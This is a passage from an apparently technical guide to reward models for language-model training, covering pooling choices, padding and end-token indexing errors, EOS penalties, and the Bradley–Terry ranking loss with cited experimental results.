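| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| End token | 0.65 |

The ranking loss contains only the scores at the end tokens of the two responses, and it raises one and lowers the other. It doesn't directly constrain the score at an earlier token such as "for", so the scores don't show that this word spoiled the summary or that the ending rescued it. Training does change the hidden states at earlier positions, because the end position takes information from them. But they change in whatever way improves the end score, and their own dot products with w are a by-product.

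Even the zero point applies only at the last token, because Huang and colleagues set it, as OpenAI had, from the final scores of human reference summaries. At other positions, the scores were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. The 0.24 at the question mark is closer to the final score. This may be because summaries often end with a question mark and the network computes something similar at both positions, but this is a guess from a single example.

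The code has to find the right position in each sequence of a padded batch. In this example, an error of two positions would turn 0.65 into −1.83 without raising an error. To get a usable score for each step of a response, a developer has to train the model with a loss at each step.

The running scores also make it easier to see what averaging does. With a linear head, averaging the hidden states and then applying the head gives the same result as scoring every position and averaging the scores:

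w·(h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·h_T + b)]/T

Here T is the number of tokens. The eleven scores shown above average −3.9, but the summary's actual score is 0.65. A developer therefore can't switch a reward model trained at the last token to averaging. The head has to be trained with the pooling method it will use, and a fair comparison of methods needs a separate training run for each.

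The formula also shows that early tokens can influence an average more than late ones. In a 300-token response, a mistake at token 10 can affect the hidden state at that token and at the 290 after it. A mistake in the last token affects only one hidden state, and the average divides its effect by 300. A wrong final answer to a long maths problem could therefore have little effect on the score, unless training makes the last hidden state respond very strongly. Reading the score at the last token avoids this dilution, but the network has to carry information about any early mistake forward through attention.

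### Mixing several readings

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that no single reading suits every task. Whether a maths solution is right may depend on its final answer, while a safety violation can be anywhere in the text. Their reward model computes three vectors. One is the hidden state at the last token of the response, and another is the average over the response. The third comes from *attention pooling*, a weighted average in which the weight of position t is

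βₜ = exp(u·hₜ + c) / Σⱼ exp(u·hⱼ + c)

where u is a learned vector and c a learned number. Each of the three vectors goes into its own small network, which turns it into a score. A gate, which receives all three vectors and an average over the prompt, then sets how much each score counts:

r(x, y) = π_L s_L + π_M s_M + π_A s_A

Here s_L, s_M and s_A are the scores from last-token, mean and attention pooling, and the weights π add up to 1. Before pooling, AdaJudge passes the hidden states through two or three extra transformer blocks and blends their outputs.

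Miao and colleagues trained this model and two simpler ones on about 40,500 human comparisons, using low-rank adaptation. The simpler models had no extra blocks; one used the last token and the other used the average. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, first on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, and then on JudgeBench, which has hard questions with objectively correct answers.

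| Starting model | Last token | Average | AdaJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 / 55.1 | 54.7 / 55.7 | 59.8 / 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.6 / 62.3 | 69.4 / 64.0 | 70.8 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 / 63.1 | 67.3 / 63.4 | 71.1 / 66.0 |

AdaJudge beat the last-token model by 1.8 to 3.8 points on RM-Bench and by 2.9 to 4.3 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has only 620 pairs, so the standard error of a single score is about two points, but a gain on both benchmarks with all three starting models is unlikely to be due to chance. Plain averaging was less consistent. On RM-Bench, it scored clearly below the last-token model when both started from Phi, above it with the smaller Qwen model, and level with it with the larger one.

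The extra blocks seem to account for much of the improvement. When Miao and colleagues removed them from the Qwen3-4B version and kept the gate, the model scored 69.8 on RM-Bench, about the same as plain averaging, and 62.6 on JudgeBench, below plain averaging. When they kept the blocks and used attention pooling alone, the scores were 69.5 and 65.1. The gate therefore adds about one point when the extra blocks are present and doesn't clearly help without them.

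The results also only weakly support the idea that each subject has a natural way to read the score. On RM-Bench's safety questions, averaging beat the last token by 5.0 and 2.7 points for the two Qwen models but trailed it by 6.4 points for Phi. With the extra blocks added to Qwen3-4B, the last token scored 84.7 on safety and the average scored 77.0. Since the better method changes with the network, the difference probably has more to do with the network than with safety.

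AdaJudge's gate gave the last token a fairly small weight in every subject, which Miao and colleagues take as a sign that the last token alone is generally not enough. This is weaker evidence against the usual method than it seems, because attention pooling can put nearly all its weight on the final position and so give almost the same reading as the last token. The training loss also penalises the gate for relying too heavily on one reading.

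AdaJudge's one large failure was with Phi on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Its accuracy was 21.1%, against 34.7% for the last-token model. Guessing would give 50%, so both models often scored the more elaborate answer above the better one, and AdaJudge's more complex way of reading the score made this worse. With the Qwen models, AdaJudge beat the last-token model by more than eight points on the same pairs, but its accuracy was still below 50%.

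### Several responses in one pass

The reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) judges answers to questions about images and videos. It joins the prompt and all the candidate responses into one sequence, with a separator token between responses, and runs the network once. It still takes each response's score from the hidden state at that response's last token, just before the separator. The separator is a fixed symbol and would have been a convenient place to read the score, so the good results described below are some evidence that a fixed symbol is optional.

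Training applies a softmax to the scores and raises the probability of the best response. With two responses, this is the same as the ranking loss. Because of the causal mask, a response's score can depend on earlier responses but not later ones. Reordering the responses can therefore change their scores, and Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to keep the model from favouring particular positions.

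One study compared pooling methods by training Molmo2, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 73,000 examples and averaging its accuracy over six benchmarks. Reading the score at the last token gave 64.8% accuracy, and averaging over the response's tokens gave 64.6%. Three ways of combining the response's first and last tokens gave between 62.7% and 63.4%. The first token's position contains information from only one token of the response, so it adds little.

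The difference of 0.2 points between the last token and the average is too small to matter. When Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four random seeds, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points on Reddit summaries and up to 1.3 on news articles. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* found similarly small differences for its Llama classifier, with averaging scoring 0.011 higher than the last token on one dataset and 0.015 lower on the other.

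Putting the responses in one sequence made a much larger difference for Molmo2. A version trained with the ordinary ranking loss to score each response separately reached 54.0%. A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, improved only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and separate scoring was slightly better on three of the six benchmarks. The gain from putting the responses in one sequence evidently depends on the starting model.

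Joint scoring also takes less computation, because the network processes the shared prompt only once. With four answers to a question about a video, it was up to 3.9 times as fast. Yang and colleagues then used each kind of reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, the policy's win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring. These results are a good reason to consider joint scoring when several responses to each prompt are available, though the experiments used at most four. Both versions used the last token, so the results aren't evidence against reading the score there.

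### Reading a frozen network

When the whole network trains, the loss at the last token adjusts the blocks to bring the relevant information there. A frozen network can't adapt, so the choice of pooling should matter more. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives an example from outside reward modelling. Its method uses a language model's hidden states to find the step at which an AI agent made a mistake, without training on labelled steps. With Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset, averaging over a step's tokens found the mistaken step 39.15% of the time, against 29.10% for using the step's last token. The paper attributes this to the last hidden state mostly reflecting what comes next. With the same model on another dataset, the two methods tied.

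In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as ordinary scalar reward models on 95,017 comparisons, then froze them. From each of six layers, they took the hidden state at the end-of-turn token, which closes the assistant's reply, and the average hidden state over the answer. They joined these twelve vectors into one. For the smaller model, each vector has 2,560 numbers, so the joined vector has 30,720. Five linear heads turn it into scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context, and the reward is the mean of these scores. They trained the heads on scores that two other language models gave to 18,800 responses.

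Over four benchmarks and both model sizes, the full design averaged 67.0%. Using only the end-of-turn states gave 66.5%, and using only the averages over the answer gave 64.9%. Adding the averages to the end-of-turn states therefore improved the result by about half a point. The end-of-turn states may have had an advantage, because the earlier training stage had probably led the network to collect evidence at the end of the response.

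The ordinary reward model from that earlier stage averaged 61.9%, so the complete system gained about five points. Most of the gain probably comes from the other language models' scores and very little from the pooling. When Wang and colleagues skipped the first stage, with its 95,017 comparisons, and trained the heads on an unadapted Qwen3, the result was 65.3%, still better than the ordinary reward model. A single head trained to predict the average of the five scores reached 66.4%, so dividing quality into five parts wasn't the main reason for the gain either.

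*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect of pooling in a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. With a frozen 20-billion-parameter backbone, pooling the last 50 output tokens raised accuracy from 62% to 65% with a simple head and from 69% to 72% with a larger transformer head. Extending the pool to 128 tokens with the larger head gave 71%. Pooling also helped by three or four points when the backbone was trainable, which doesn't fit the explanation that only frozen networks need it. Perhaps there was too little data to teach the backbone to gather all the information at the last token. The human study supplied only 572 annotated questions, so these differences may also depend on a small number of test cases.

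These results are not a strong enough reason to give up the last token when training a whole network on ordinary comparisons. Averaging does better about as often as it does worse. AdaJudge's gain of two to four points is more consistent, but its extra blocks slow every scoring call. Miao and colleagues also tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters and measured only how well they rank answers, so it is unknown whether AdaJudge's scores would train a better policy. With a frozen backbone, appending an average of the response's hidden states to the end state is worth trying, because the network has already computed those states and only the head needs to be wider.

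## Preparing the input: templates, padding and missing end tokens

A reward model returns a number for any sequence of tokens, including one in the wrong format. If the code builds the sequence differently from the way it did in training, or takes the score from the wrong position, it usually raises no error and the score looks normal. Preparing the input takes six steps:

1. Put the conversation into the same template as in training.
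2. Join the prompt and the response.
3. Add the end token.
4. Pad the sequences in a batch to the same length.
5. Build the attention mask, which has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token.
6. Find the index of the token that gives the score.

### Template and spacing

A chat model's template is a fixed pattern of markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. The template for the Reddit summaries is simpler, with labels for the forum, title and post, then "TL;DR:" to introduce the summary. Because the hidden state at each position depends on earlier tokens, changing the template can alter the hidden state at the last token even if the response stays the same.

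Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* shows the effect on an open reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost. On 985 pairs of responses, the preferred responses scored 3.61 on average with the right template and 2.68 with a wrong one. The model's agreement with the preference labels hardly changed, at 45.2% and 46.6%. (It is a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful text, so agreement below 50% isn't a fault in itself.)

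A test of agreement can therefore miss a wrong template. A shift of 0.9 points in both scores cancels out when the code compares two responses, but not when it compares a score with a fixed number, such as Llama 2's safety threshold of 0.15 or the penalty for unfinished responses described below.

The placement of spaces affects the tokens too. Huang and colleagues leave no space after "TL;DR:" and start every summary with a space. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " long" can be a single token. Moving the space to the end of the prompt would produce different tokens from the same text.

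The order in which text is joined and tokenized can cause a similar mismatch. According to TRL's documentation, RewardTrainer, a training tool in Hugging Face's TRL library, joins the prompt and response as text and then splits the result into tokens. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces tokens directly, and the code usually appends them to the prompt's tokens. The two methods can give different tokens where the prompt meets the response.

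### Adding the end token and keeping it

The end token goes directly after the response, but a length limit can remove it. Interconnects printed a batch in which the tokenizer had truncated two of the five sequences from the right. Neither had an end token, although the setting that adds one was on. Both also began with two start tokens, probably because the template and the tokenizer had each added one. Code that adds special tokens should first check whether they are already there.

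Interconnects solved the length problem by turning truncation off. Huang and colleagues instead shorten any prompt over 512 tokens by removing the last paragraph of the post, which cut one example from 519 tokens to 449. The response and its end token stay intact. RewardTrainer drops a training pair if either sequence exceeds a limit, which is 1,024 tokens by default. This protects the end tokens, but the reward model is not trained on long responses, which the policy may later write.

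### Padding and the index

The code processes a batch of sequences as a rectangular grid of numbers, so the sequences must all be the same length. Suppose the prompt "Say hi" and the response "Hello!" are two tokens each, followed by an end token. If the longest sequence in the batch has seven tokens, this five-token sequence needs two padding tokens, on either the left or the right. Python, the usual language for this work, counts positions from 0.

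| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right padding | Say | hi | Hello | ! | End | Pad | Pad |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left padding | Pad | Pad | Say | hi | Hello | ! | End |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common formula finds the index of the last token by adding up the mask and subtracting one. With right padding, this gives 5 − 1 = 4, the index of the end token. With left padding, the result is still 4, but that is now the index of "Hello", the first token of the response.

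With k padding tokens on the left, the formula gives a position k tokens too early. If there are more padding tokens than response tokens, that position is in the prompt or the padding, where the score can't depend on the response. The error appears only when a text shares a batch with a longer one, because the longest sequence in a batch has no padding, and neither does a text processed alone.

The example code in Lambert's textbook uses this formula to find the "last non-pad token" but doesn't mention that it needs right padding. Wen and Tan (2026), in *Beyond Generative Decoding*, use it in a model that scores sentiment, but present it as a rule for right padding. In Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, the last decoder to use the formula was the classifier built on BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text. The classifier gave wrong scores for left-padded text without raising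 an error. In June 2026, Sun, in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, replaced the formula with the rule the library's other decoders already used.

Developers can't easily avoid left padding, because a policy that writes responses in batches needs it. Each new token goes at the right-hand end, and right padding would put filler between the prompt and the response. Huang and colleagues therefore pad on the right when they train the reward model. When they train the policy, they pad the prompts on the left to 512 tokens, let the policy write up to 53 more, and replace everything after the end token with padding. The sequence then has padding on both sides:

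| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Pad | Say | hi | Hello | ! | End | Pad |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here the end token is at index 5, and the mask formula gives index 4, the exclamation mark.

Left padding also makes the attention mask essential, because the padding comes before the text and only the attention mask keeps the real tokens from attending to it. With right padding, the causal mask already keeps the end token from attending to the padding after it.

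Position numbers should also ignore padding, so "Say" should have position 0 however much padding comes before it. A test script that Huang published under the username vwxyzjn sets each token's position to the number of real tokens before it. In the left-padded example, the five real tokens get positions 0 to 4.

When the code handles all this correctly, the padding side hardly matters. Huang and colleagues measured an average score difference of about −0.0005 between left and right padding for their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. That is negligible when scores vary by a point or two between responses, although larger positive and negative differences could cancel out in the average.

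### When padding and the end token share an id

Every token in the vocabulary has a numeric id. Many language models come without a padding token, so developers often reuse the end token for padding. An older Hugging Face guide does this in its example, and RewardTrainer still does it by default if the tokenizer has no padding token.

The right-padded example then ends in three identical tokens, at indices 4, 5 and 6. Another common rule subtracts one from the index of the first padding token. Here it gives index 3, the exclamation mark, because the real end token at index 4 is identical to the padding. The table compares this rule with four others. In the last column, the mask still has a 1 for the real end token.

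| Rule | Right padding | Left padding | Both sides | Right padding, shared id |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the mask, minus one | 4 | 4 (wrong) | 4 (wrong) | 4 |
| First padding token, minus one | 4 | −1 (right by luck) | −1 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) |
| First padding token after the prompt, minus one | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 (wrong) |
| Last token whose id isn't the padding id | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 (wrong) |
| Last 1 in the mask | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

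When a padding token is at index 0, the resulting index is −1, which in Python means the last position. That position holds the end token if the padding is only on the left, but a padding token if there is padding on both sides.

Reading the score at the last 1 in the mask always works if the mask is built from the true sequence lengths. Some code instead builds the mask by comparing each id with the padding id. If the padding and end tokens share an id, this puts a 0 at the real end token, and the score is again read one token too early. A developer who has to use a shared id can also find the first end token after the prompt and read the score there.

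Open-source implementations find the last token in different ways. The Transformers code from Hugging Face (2025), which RewardTrainer uses, takes the last token whose id isn't the padding id. This handles padding on either side but misses an end token that shares the padding id. Huang's script looks for the first padding token after the prompt, which is safe in that pipeline because the padding token has its own id. The OpenRLHF library takes the token at the last 1 in the attention mask.

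A reward model can still work without the end token. If the same code trains the model and later uses it, the head learns to score the last text token, which did better than the end token in the test by Cheng and colleagues. But the hidden state at that token can't depend on an end token after it, so the score is the same whether or not the response is finished. If another program reads the score at the end token, it uses a position that the ranking loss never trained.

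Using the same token for padding and for the end of a reply is riskier in conversations with several turns. If each reply ends in that token, a search for the first padding token from the start of the sequence stops at the end of the first reply. The reward model then gives the same score to every possible final answer.

Another reason Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token is that it lets the policy learn to stop. Supervised fine-tuning leaves padding out of the loss. If the end token has the same id, it is left out too, and the model never learns to produce it. The model then often keeps writing after the summary should have ended. With separate tokens, their final policies always learned to stop.

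### Responses that never finish

Even a well-trained policy sometimes reaches the length limit in the middle of a sentence. The sequence then has no end token, so the last real token is an ordinary word. The reward model still returns a score there, but it has no defined meaning because the ranking loss only used scores at end tokens. In the summary whose token-by-token scores Huang and colleagues printed, stopping after "alone" would have given a score of −1.83, and stopping one token later would have given 0.24.

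When a response has no end token, the usual solution is to ignore the reward model's score and give a fixed low reward, often called the *EOS trick*. Huang and colleagues use −1. They suspect that OpenAI's summarisation project did the same, based on earlier work and on the released policy, which always finished within 48 tokens. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a large negative number such as −10 for responses that reach their limit of 1,024 tokens. Like Huang and colleagues, they use the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. None of the five earlier open implementations they compare with their own used the trick.

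The penalty trains the policy to finish before the limit, regardless of quality. A good summary that needs 60 tokens gets the same −1 as 53 tokens of nonsense. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 53 because the longest human reference summary had 53 tokens in their tokenizer. Their comparison data contained summaries of up to 169 tokens, so the reward model was trained on some finished summaries about three times as long as the policy could write.

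A score of −1 for an unfinished response is a penalty only if most finished responses score higher. For one Reddit post, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −1.66 to the human summary and −3.42 to a complete summary from the supervised fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model would have scored 2.4 points higher by rambling on to the length limit. A policy trained with PPO scored 2.87 on the same post, so it gained almost four points by finishing. The final policies always learned to stop, so the incentive not to stop evidently didn't last, but it could do more harm with a weaker starting policy or harder prompts.

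The penalty also depends on the zero point of the scores. Huang and colleagues set this zero point with a shift stored in the head's bias. The standard Transformers head has no bias, so a developer who uses it has to apply the shift separately. If the shift is lost, −1 could fall anywhere in the range of scores. Ivison and colleagues don't shift or rescale their scores. A value of −10 is a simple way to stay below nearly all of them, unless the reward model's range is unusually wide.

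A very large penalty for an unfinished response can shrink the differences between the scores of the finished ones. Suppose 63 finished responses in a batch of 64 have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the one unfinished response gets −10. The standard deviation of the whole batch rises to about 1.6. If the training code then rescales the batch to a standard deviation of 1, the differences between the 63 finished responses' scores shrink by more than a third.

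According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, TRL's current version of the trick subtracts a fixed amount from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score. With a penalty of 1, the summary above would get −2.83 if the limit fell after "alone" and −0.76 if it fell one token later, so the policy could in principle learn to reach the limit at a question mark. Replacing the score avoids this problem. The penalty and the setting that cuts the response at the end token are both off by default, so a developer has to turn them on.

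If nearly every response is unfinished, a fixed penalty makes nearly all the rewards the same, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. This can happen when the padding and end tokens share an id and the policy has not learned to stop as a result. TRL logs the number of end tokens the policy produces. A count near zero at the start of training is a reason to go back to supervised fine-tuning before changing the penalty.

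A penalty can also increase gradually. TRL offers one that depends only on length. With a limit of 100 tokens and a margin of 20, a response loses nothing up to 80 tokens, half a point at 90 and a full point above 100. This gives the policy a training signal before its responses reach the limit, but it also lowers the reward for a good answer of 95 tokens.

### Quick tests

A developer can find most of these errors in a few minutes with a small batch of texts of very different lengths. The most direct check is to print the token at the chosen index for each text, which should always be the end token for finished responses. The developer can also find differences in template, spacing and start tokens by printing all the tokens for one conversation from both the training code and the code that scores the policy's responses.

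Next, the developer can put five copies of one text in a batch and check that they all get the same score. Interconnects did this with a reward model built on DeBERTa and got −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, with no warning. Another model correctly returned −1.1133 five times. If the scores also change between runs of the same batch, the model may still be using dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

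The developer should then score a short text alone and again beside a much longer one. The mask formula passes when the text is alone but fails when the text is padded on the left to match the longer one. vwxyzjn's script scores four human summaries with right padding, then again with the prompts padded on the left, and finally scores two of them in a smaller batch.

The results won't be exactly equal, because computers round differently for different batch shapes, especially in 16-bit formats. It is best to compare the largest difference for any single text with the typical gap between a preferred and a rejected response. When Interconnects ran the cost model with the wrong template and the original padding and truncation settings, agreement was 43.1% at a batch size of 1 and 47.7% at a batch size of 5. The average scores were almost identical in the two runs, so the changes probably came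 from pairs with nearly equal scores.

Finally, the developer can remove the end token from a finished response and score it again. This moves the reading to the last text token, which should normally change the score. If the score stays exactly the same, the code was never using the end token.

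## Training the reward model on comparisons

Before training, the new scalar head's scores are unrelated to response quality. The model learns to score quality from human comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a response that a person chose and one that the person rejected.

### Why people compare responses

Training the network to predict people's ratings of each response, say from 1 to 10, has two drawbacks compared with training it on comparisons. First, Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Second, labellers use a scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Comparisons reduce this problem because a strict labeller is equally strict with both responses.

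*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings against comparisons. Fifteen experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, once by rating each painting from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two paintings at a time. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons in a control with equal numbers of judgements. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities, so comparisons may help less when labellers mainly check facts.

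*SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video, points out that comparisons add noise when two outputs are about equally good, because people have to break the tie arbitrarily. A choice also doesn't record whether both responses were excellent or both were terrible. Some developers therefore collect more detail. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Most developers still reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for training.

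### Deriving the loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A network's output can be negative, so the reward model's score r stands for the logarithm of the strength, p = eʳ. With r_c for the chosen response's score and r_r for the rejected one's, dividing the top and bottom by e to the power r_c gives

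P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_c − r_r))) = σ(r_c − r_r)

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Each comparison then contributes the ranking loss:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

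According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, this formula assumes that each response has a true score, and that a labeller adds a personal error to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, σ gives the exact probability of the labeller's choice. Normally distributed errors give a similar model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

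The gradient shows how training changes the scores:

∂L/∂r_c = −σ(r_r − r_c)  and  ∂L/∂r_r = +σ(r_r − r_c)

Gradient descent pushes the chosen score r_c up and the rejected score r_r down with equal strength. That strength is σ(r_r − r_c), the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. For the head's weight vector w, the gradient is −σ(r_r − r_c)(h_c − h_r), where h_c and h_r are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses. Each update therefore moves w a little in the direction of h_c − h_r.

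Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score then has a magnitude of 0.731 instead of 0.269, which is 2.7 times as large.

| r_c − r_r | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Push on each score |
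|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The gradient is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly, but it never reaches zero. Even when the model ranks a pair correctly, training on that pair again pushes its two scores further apart.

### Scores have no natural zero

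Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.5 and 10.5. The difference is still 1, so the probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same. A score on its own therefore doesn't show whether a response is good.

Scores can also shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any function of the prompt to the score leaves every preference probability unchanged, as long as both responses answer the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a tax explanation scores 1, the poem isn't necessarily better, because training never compared responses to different prompts. The same network scores responses to every prompt, which probably keeps the shifts from being completely arbitrary, but a developer shouldn't rely on comparisons between prompts without testing them.

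Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons, with four random seeds each. The average score on validation data was 2.1 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.9 for the 2.8-billion one and 4.8 for the 6.9-billion one. For the middle size, this average had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, more than the 1.4-point spread of scores within a model. The gaps between scores can also differ. A one-point gap means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so for the same difference in quality, a model learns larger gaps from consistent labellers than from erratic ones.

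Labellers could in principle compare responses to different prompts, which would make scores comparable across prompts. Sun and colleagues simulated this with 40,000 comparisons and got better reward models than from same-prompt comparisons, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But their labellers were other reward models, which score every text on one scale. A person may not be able to say sensibly whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax.

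### From ranking pairs to scoring single responses

Training uses pairs of responses, but the standard network scores each response separately, and only the loss combines the two scores. The trained network can therefore score a single response. Whether that score is useful depends on how well the network generalises.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward-model datasets with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate each model's strength separately. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, and the data doesn't include the responses the policy will write later.

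The reward model learns a function from text to score, so it can score a response that was never compared with another, much as a sports analyst might predict a new team's strength from its players and budget. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a small network on fixed text embeddings recovers the true scores up to a constant. They assume that a true score exists and varies smoothly with the embedding. Their result doesn't guarantee accurate scores for responses unlike those in the data.

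The comparisons also have to connect the kinds of response the model will score. If labellers compare refusals only with other refusals and essays only with other essays, the data contain little evidence about whether an essay beats a refusal. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of this called connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions can agree closely on the training comparisons but differ on the test responses.

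One study trained linear heads on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% accuracy. Two safety-focused datasets gave 74.0% and 74.8%. Their score gaps were nearly as large as UltraFeedback's, but they had lower connectivity to the test set. The fourth dataset, SHP, had the highest connectivity but smaller gaps, and gave 78.4%. With only four datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences. The test labels also came from another reward model.

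Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several responses, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the score gaps. The best policy there multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(r/β), so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β.

If only the order of the responses matters, an ordinary classifier can replace the ranking loss. Sun and colleagues trained one to predict whether a response had won or lost its comparison, without showing it the other response. In their simulations on frozen embeddings, the ranking loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better when more were, as is probably the case with human labels. But the classifier is trained to count a good response as a failure if it lost to a better one,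 and the simulations don't show how well it would work when the whole network is trained.

### Ranking several responses at once

A labeller who has read a long prompt can judge several responses with little extra effort, so Ziegler and colleagues showed people four responses at a time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 training prompts and had labellers rank four to nine responses to each.

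A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

L = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) Σ log σ(r_c − r_r)

Without the average, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. The researchers dropped pairs that labellers marked as tied.

All pairs from one prompt went into the same training step. For nine responses, the network had to process only nine sequences, because the code could reuse their scores in all 36 comparisons. Processing each pair separately would have taken 72 sequences. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

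Keeping the pairs together also prevented overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response in a nine-way ranking belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling can spread it over eight separate updates, giving the network eight chances to memorise the text and how the labeller ranked it. The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 independent judgements, since ranking A above B and B above C already implies that A ranks above C.

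When all the pairs from a prompt are in the same batch, each response contributes to one update, and opposing pushes on its score partly cancel. If all nine scores start out equal, the top-ranked response gets eight pushes up, while the fifth-ranked gets four up and four down, so its score stays the same.

The same problem limits training to one *epoch*, a single pass through the data. Further epochs quickly made InstructGPT's reward model worse on validation data, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Ziegler et al. and Huang et al. also trained for one epoch, which Lambert calls the most common practice. The ranking loss makes repetition riskier because its gradient never reaches zero. Once the network has memorised a pair, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two scores, and if the labeller made a mistake, the model becomes confidently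 wrong.

A developer can also model the whole ranking at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has a softmax probability. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Ziegler and colleagues used only the first factor, because their labellers picked the best of four responses and didn't rank the rest. Lambert notes that the reward model for Starling, an early open chat model, used all the factors.

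### How accurate the result can be

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned the habits of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those of the held-out group, so most of what they learned carries over to other labellers. But OpenAI had picked all the labellers through the same screening test, partly for agreeing with its researchers' comparisons, so the result may not extend to the general public.

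A model with 72.4% accuracy has not necessarily reached the limit, even though the training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A model that always predicts the more popular response can match a single labeller more often than two labellers match each other. Suppose every pair is equally hard and each labeller picks the more popular response with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 0.84. In that case, a model that always predicts the more popular response would be right about 84% of the time.

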